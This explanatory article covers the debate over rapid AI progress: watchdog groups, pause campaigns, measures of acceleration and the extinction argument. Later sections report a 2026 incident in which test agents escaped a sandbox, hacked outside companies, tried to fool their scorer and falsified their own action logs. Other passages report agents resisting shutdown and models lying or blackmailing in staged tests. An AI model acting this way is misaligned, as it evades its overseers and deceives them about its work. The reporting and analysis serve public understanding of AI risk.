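# Public concern about rapid AI progress and how society should steer it

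## What is the concern, and who voices it?

The concern is that artificial intelligence is gaining abilities faster than people can understand, test or control it. For years this worry was mostly confined to a small circle of researchers and philosophers. Between 2023 and 2026 it spread to legislators, a wider group of scientists and finally the heads of the companies that build the technology. People who share the worry disagree sharply about the remedy. Some want a ban on the most powerful kinds of AI, some want a slowdown that all the companies accept together, and others want safety rules that don't limit the speed of progress.

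The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's answers improve. The engineers don't write the rules the model follows, and nobody can tell from the numbers everything it has learned or how it will behave in a new situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that took up the problem in 2000, has tried to bring the phrase "grown, not crafted" into public debate to describe this (MIRI, 2025).

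Compute is the processing power companies use to train and run these models. It matters to policy because it comes from physical chips in large data centres, which a government could in principle find and count.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Definitions vary, and the standard keeps changing. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves), used to list discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably do one day. It has since crossed that item out, with a footnote explaining that AI can now do it.

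Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but campaigners sometimes use the word differently. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system that outthinks every scientist but can only answer questions from inside a sealed laboratory would be superintelligent in the usual sense but weaker than a nation. Readers of petitions and opinion polls on superintelligence need to know which sense the organisers meant.

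Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. METR's staff think shallow attempts at alignment can produce a model that flatters or deceives people. If alignment fails in a system broadly more capable than humans, the feared result is loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This could happen without anyone wanting it. In METR's account, decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it but fail to agree on a response, and events could then move too fast for anyone to react.

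That last possibility is why people worry about the pace of progress as well as the power of any one model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. If AI came to do the research as well, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

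MIRI holds the bleakest view. Its president, Nate Soares, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI calls this the most direct extrapolation from the evidence. Many other people, including some who take AI risk seriously, reject the premises. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that even in the small world of AI-safety nonprofits, the consensus was that such extreme risks were a few years away and not inevitable, though people there had quickly grown more pessimistic over the preceding weeks.

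Steering a technology means that a society deliberately chooses how fast it develops, in what direction, or for which uses. The word comes up often in this debate partly because of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that dates from 2014. In *Our mission*, FLI gives its purpose as steering "transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". FLI opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity and favours AI that solves real human problems, which is a preference about direction. A six-month halt to training would be a choice of pace, and a law against face recognition in schools would be a choice of use.

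### The watchdogs and their money

Watchdog organisations are groups outside the AI companies that monitor, grade or test them, or campaign about them. Their jobs and budgets differ considerably.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the largest of the groups with public accounts that campaign for a halt. Its *Finances* page reports that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its biggest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. Elon Musk had earlier provided the seed money for its first research grants. FLI now refuses money from governments and from AI companies, including Musk's. One past donor, Jaan Tallinn, is a voting member of its five-person board, but the institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns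 Over FLI's Shift In Strategy*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site and so a fairly weak source, reported that Buterin disagreed with FLI's recent turn to political action and would rather support open-source defensive technology.

Until about 2022, MIRI did technical research on how to build very capable AI safely, then switched to warning about the dangers of AI. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025. That December it sought $6 million in donations and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also directs money to METR.

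ControlAI tries to persuade legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff say they have briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and they list over 125 British lawmakers as supporters of the campaign. ControlAI operates as a nonprofit in Britain and the United States, but its *About Us* page does not identify its funders.

PauseAI, a Dutch foundation since February 2024, tries to supply the voter support that professional lobbyists lack. Its organisers describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but could not act without public support. PauseAI puts its total funding since 2023 at about $600,000, far less than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spends in a year. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, a separate American organisation. Some of the groups calling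 for a halt therefore share a funding source, so counting organisations overstates how many independent sources of support the cause has.

Evaluators measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, and most of them don't campaign. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donors such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, by the British government's AI Security Institute, and through a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free use of their models, without which much of its testing would be very expensive. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 its researchers showed that some AI agents resist being shut down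 even when instructed to allow it.

Companies can influence their outside evaluators by means other than money. METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Mother Jones noted that, during the project, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's November 2026 report on the company, who declined. METR disclosed the offer itself and now requires researchers who receive such an offer to step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this shows that METR slanted any finding, but the people who build frontier AI, test it and warn about it often know one another well, and the independence of outside evaluators is a matter of degree.

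Digital-rights and accountability groups are concerned instead with harm that AI is already doing and that has identifiable beneficiaries. To them, talk of future superintelligence can look like a distraction. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, campaigns against commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few firms and the lack of public accountability. Foundations fund it, and it accepts no corporate donations. Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, came to AI after long campaigns over surveillance and internet freedom. The divide between such groups and those focused on superintelligence is less clear than it once was. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists addiction, psychological harm to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as damage AI is doing today, and places uncontrollable superintelligence at the far end of the same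 path. The institute also denies any affiliation with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many AI-safety organisations grew.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is hard to classify by role because it both campaigns on AI and grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. FLI chose the panel and campaigns against what most of those companies are trying to build, which is relevant when interpreting the grades.

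The remaining group is official scientific bodies, which assess the evidence on AI and do not campaign for a halt. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a government summit in Britain in 2023 and reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* noted that the report's 2026 edition drew attention to human autonomy and effects on the labour market. The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give governments a shared account of the evidence.

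### From the pause letter to the calls for a slowdown

The public argument has a short history, and most of it falls in two bursts, in 2023 and 2026.

- 22 March 2023: FLI published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
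- 22 October 2025: FLI launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with signatories as far apart as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.
- Late July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort, Fortune (2026) reported, to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
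- 9 September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same period, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, recount.

Later proposals keep returning to the terms of the 2023 pause letter. FLI asked for a public, verifiable six-month pause that included all the key actors, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the six months, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on existing models could continue. FLI also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and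 government tracking of large pools of compute.

The letter's first argument is about control. It says companies were racing to build systems that no one, including their creators, could understand or predict. The second is about legitimacy. In FLI's view, the decision whether to automate all jobs, or to create minds that might replace us, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", even if the engineering went perfectly. The letter's weak point was its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", because it included no measure of power that an inspector could use to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. It is also not obvious why six months should be enough, since FLI held that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident of their effects. FLI's 2025 statement replaced the time limit with conditions.

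The May 2023 statement was much less demanding than the letter, and its signatories included people who would never have agreed to the letter's terms. Its single sentence calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", but does not commit anyone to a pause, a law or any other measure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign.

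Some readers suspected the warning was a sales pitch, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is partly reasonable, since a company that calls its product potentially world-ending is also calling it extraordinarily powerful. But a sales motive explains the executives' signatures better than those of the other signatories, who included professors of nuclear technology, climate change and pandemics with no model to sell.

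The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. A year later, FLI's Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, with vast new spending on infrastructure. Governments did more than the companies, but none of their measures limited the pace of development. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on safe AI at the British summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Aguirre welcomed these steps, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to them, because it appeared just after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention.

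By the summer of 2026, some of the companies were using the letter's language. Axios reported that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from stopping for long on its own. FLI had recognized that problem in 2023, so it asked for a pause that included everyone and that outsiders could verify.

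## Is AI capability advancing in leaps?

People who want AI to slow down often treat three claims as one. The first is that AI is improving fast. The second is that its capabilities jumped above their earlier trend at some identifiable moment. The third, and most alarming, is that AI now speeds up its own development, so progress will keep getting faster. Each claim needs its own evidence, because progress can be fast without any jump, and a jump can come from one large investment without any contribution from AI.

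### Measuring the pace

Within a year or two, the best AI models get nearly everything right on any single test, so no one test can track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI explains that its researchers assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score is about 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and approaches 100% as its capability rises above that. The researchers choose the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the overlaps link easy old tests to hard new ones, so even models that never took the same test can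 be placed on one scale.

Epoch AI set the scale of its capability index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169. These points have no natural size, though. The essay *General capability* compares them to IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same gain in cleverness as going from 115 to 130, and says the spacing depends on modelling assumptions. An apparent bend in the index could therefore come partly from how its builders spaced the scale.

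METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of computing tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call that length the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, so the horizon doesn't mean people should hand such tasks over to it.

From 2019 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, growing a little over threefold each year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, which means it doubled about every three and a half months. The UN's scientific panel on AI puts the doubling time at four to seven months, a range that runs from about threefold to eightfold growth per year. The estimate depends heavily on which models the analyst starts the trend line from.

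Progress sped up in 2024 on both measures. Epoch AI found that growth in its index accelerated by 90% that April, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. The most likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the companies' heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. This held on three of the measures it used, but a fourth showed no acceleration, and several other curves fitted the data nearly as well.

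There is strong evidence that AI progress is fast, and fairly good evidence that it sped up in 2024. But the speedup came before AI was doing much of the AI companies' research, so it is little evidence of whether AI can accelerate its own development. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already took up a sizeable share of the companies' compute.

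### A candidate leap: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing a leap in its hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations to secure their own software. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means using them to break into systems. Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at this, so progress at the earlier pace would have reached the same level around November. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

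The jump in general ability was smaller. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the trend. If Mythos had already been transforming Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too, although new research takes time to reach a finished model.

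Two explanations fit that pattern. Mythos may have been a one-time jump, perhaps because it belonged to a larger family of models, with progress then returning to its earlier pace. Or it may have been the start of faster progress. Released models alone were not enough to tell which, because companies use their newest systems internally for months before selling them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

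Four METR researchers worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined training compute, headcount, internal surveys and the scores of unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

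The main public evidence is AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the report alarming, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could fairly have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

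A jump still explains part of the result. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. This is an amateur re-plot of a handful of points, but it illustrates how much the answer depends on where the analyst places the change in slope. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that in METR's own checks, reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

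The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

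METR's researchers did not fully agree among themselves either, Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The researchers acknowledged that they might have overstated the change, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look faster by comparison. They saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in, and they were not confident in it.

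The doubling may not extend to the whole industry. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI published its own figures two weeks after METR's report and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. METR's finding is decent evidence that one leading company has sped up, but weaker evidence about why.

### How much of the research AI now does

Anthropic estimates that Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to about 46% in October. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

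Such shares are hard to convert into a speed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, though the company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work in the spring, the typical respondent thought AI had raised its value by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew how often people overrate their gains from AI, gave the lowest answers of any group. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated that AI sped them up around twelvefold. METR treated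 those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company equally.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling research effort, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because easy ideas run out sooner when people work through them faster. That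 is close to the twelvefold figure in the polls, but the polls are very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support. The calculation also depends on an assumed split between labour and compute that nobody outside the companies can verify.

### When progress feeds on itself

Even a tenfold speed-up for researchers would not necessarily lead to runaway progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the speed-up may only keep progress going at the same rate. Economists have a simple way to compare these two effects.

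Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let I be the total research effort that has gone into improving it. Suppose S grows as I to the power *r*. The exponent *r* measures how effectively research improves the software. If *r* = 1, doubling the total effort doubles the quality, and if *r* is lower, the quality less than doubles.

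To double S, then, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before it. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

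With *r* = 1.5 the result is about 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. With *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. With *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. If the first doubling takes six months, the differences between these cases soon become very large.

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
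|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth doubling | 3.0 months | 6 months | 14.6 months |
| Total for ten doublings | about 2 years | 5 years | about 27 years |

Researchers call the left-hand column an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving itself. The formula can't hold forever, because it would predict infinite progress in a finite time. Physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, but nobody knows how far off that is.

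*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest public assessment of whether that could happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million of them, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. To get this figure, they divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number an AI model uses on a day's worth of research, then allow for a tenfold error.

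For *r* they rely on Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three branches of AI research. Their central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, are all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three branches *r* could easily be below the threshold, where progress slows.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more complex formula, which doesn't assume that twice as many researchers do exactly twice as much research in a month. With the average of the published estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement, and find that progress would be ten times faster after about seventeen months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But the estimates behind this result imply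 that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by about 2.6, which seems inconsistent with Chan and colleagues' warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

They also explain why *r* may be too high. The data come from years in which companies were adding compute quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which is crude. Other omissions push the estimate down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

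A shortage of compute could stop the process altogether. An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it, and tests use chips. In the extreme case, where progress depends on experiments and the chips allow only a fixed number of them, extra AI researchers add nothing. Effort then no longer arrives twice as fast after each doubling, so at *r* = 1.5 every doubling takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.79 times. Whether compute is such an obstacle depends on how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis Chan and colleagues cite, found that an explosion through software alone is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can learn enough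 from small tests, the obstacle mostly disappears. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed.

Long training runs could also slow progress, because they can take three months or more no matter how many researchers there are. Shortages of training data and tasks that AI still can't do could slow it too. Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet help enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

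### The doubters' case

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do.

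The gap exists because a model can make huge numbers of attempts and learn from each one when a computer can check the answer, and progress on such tasks has been spectacular. By November 2026 the best models were already superhuman at mathematics, according to Mother Jones. Judgements such as which product to build, or whether a policy is working, can't be checked so quickly. The common measures of AI consist mostly of checkable tasks, so they cover the areas where AI improves fastest. The newsletter Understanding AI made this point about METR's time horizon. It added that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, which left too few difficult tasks to show how much better it was than its predecessors. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

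The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks offers limited reassurance, because much of AI research is easy to check. An agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the result improved. Chan and colleagues expect much slower progress in biology, where experiments are slow and noisy. An AI could therefore become very good at improving AI, and keep the feedback loop going, while remaining a poor manager or doctor. The open-ended part of AI research is mostly judging which questions are worth the compute, and AI's record there is uneven. In some situations AI systems already predict better than experts which research ideas will work, yet GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

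The doubters' strongest argument is that important data is missing. A sound estimate of *r* requires knowing how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI workers, and only the companies know that. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who believes that progress is accelerating dramatically, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report, which was about a hundred pages long before Anthropic's cuts, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

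## What dangers do watchdog organisations see in rapid progress?

Watchdog groups object to rapid AI progress because of where they think it leads, and their texts describe four dangers. The first is that a system escapes human control and kills everyone. The second is that competition between companies keeps them all from being careful. The third is the power of a few firms and the harm they already do. The fourth is that people lose their work, their dignity and their say over their own lives. Many groups warn of more than one of these dangers, but each danger leads to different demands.

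### The argument for extinction

The fullest version of the extinction case is MIRI's *The Problem*, which comes down to five premises:

1. AI will not stop improving at the level of the best humans, so companies that keep going will build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently and work around whatever gets in its way.
3. Developers using anything like present methods cannot choose those goals, so the system will very probably have goals that nobody intended.
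4. For almost any goal, it helps to gain resources and to stop people from interfering, so the system would come into conflict with people.
5. The system would win.

Based on this reasoning, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The argument doesn't require the system to hate anyone, just as builders can clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

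Premise 1 is partly a claim about speed. MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and was better than any human player three days later. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can score every game, which is not true of most human work. Speed matters because MIRI thinks developers will have to get a superintelligence right on the first critical try. If near-human systems were around for several years first, researchers could study and correct them while they were still too weak to overpower anyone. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* thought a three-year window like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. MIRI replies that tests on weak systems reveal little, since even a fairly unintelligent scheming system would behave well until it had a real chance to seize power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the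 basic AI x-risk case* states the argument with rapid takeover as only one of several ways for badly motivated systems to end up in control.

To support premise 2, MIRI points to Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan when an opponent blocks it and never stops trying to win. MIRI argues that long, difficult projects require the same persistence, so companies that want AI to carry them out will end up building persistent AI. This is plausible, but Stockfish's persistence ends with the game, and it doesn't try to acquire more computers for the next one. A system can be persistent within a task without having a goal that outlasts it, and premise 4 requires such a goal.

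Premise 3 rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sugar and fat, which were once reliable signs of good food and are now the basis of junk food. MIRI expects training to go wrong in the same way, by instilling stand-ins for the goal the developers intended. Unlike evolution, though, developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and train it again, and MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection. MIRI's laboratory evidence is also limited. Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them hidden in later tests. This shows that testing can miss a bad goal, but the researchers had put the goal there themselves. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* adds that AI systems have lied, blackmailed and even tried to kill in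 staged tests to avoid being shut down. ControlAI grants that today's systems are not yet powerful or autonomous enough to do catastrophic harm this way.

Some optimists answer premise 4 with the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone better at everything gains from trading with someone worse. They argue that a superintelligence would therefore have a reason to keep people around. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and that people stopped keeping most of their horses once they had cars.

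Premise 5 is easier to picture. A mind that worked 10,000 times as fast as a human one would get through about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would hold it back, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. But it argues that a fast thinker could plan like the designers of space probes, who do most of their testing cheaply in simulation.

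Reaching the 90% figure requires about 98% confidence in each of the five premises, given the ones before it. If each had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation is crude, because splitting an argument into more steps always lowers the product, but it helps explain how people can accept the outline of MIRI's case and arrive at a much lower probability. A lower probability can still be alarming. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI asks whether anyone would board a test flight if the plane's engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. In a survey of AI researchers, 14% was the mean estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome, though the median was 5%.

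### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a real case added to the evidence from staged ones. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in a closed environment and without the safeguards it puts on its products. It gave them problems so hard that some may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into an application on the cloud platform Modal.

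OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety group, to investigate. The two groups counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a trick for producing the test answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. None of this improved their results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer.

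OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and named several causes. Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and they adopted goals from one another without much scrutiny. OpenAI also blamed itself. For these tests, it had not switched on its tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it estimates would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

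The incident supports premises 2 and 3, because the agents were persistent and nobody intended what they did. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compared the case with a list of warning signs for loss of control. It identified two of them, acquiring resources without permission and pursuing a trained goal in a way the developers didn't mean. There was also a small version of premise 4, when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group.

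The incident is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to get a high test score, which is close to what training rewards, and the investigators reported no plan to harm people or hold power for its own sake. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it adds around ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. Staff could stop the agents once they noticed them, so this was not a loss of control in the usual sense, but nobody at OpenAI noticed for more than a week.

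The details are uncertain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the investigators had six days and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they didn't believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, so it is hard to judge how far those instructions encouraged their behaviour.

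Cotra called relying on better-sealed test environments a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes. She wants rules that bind every company equally.

### A race that no company can leave

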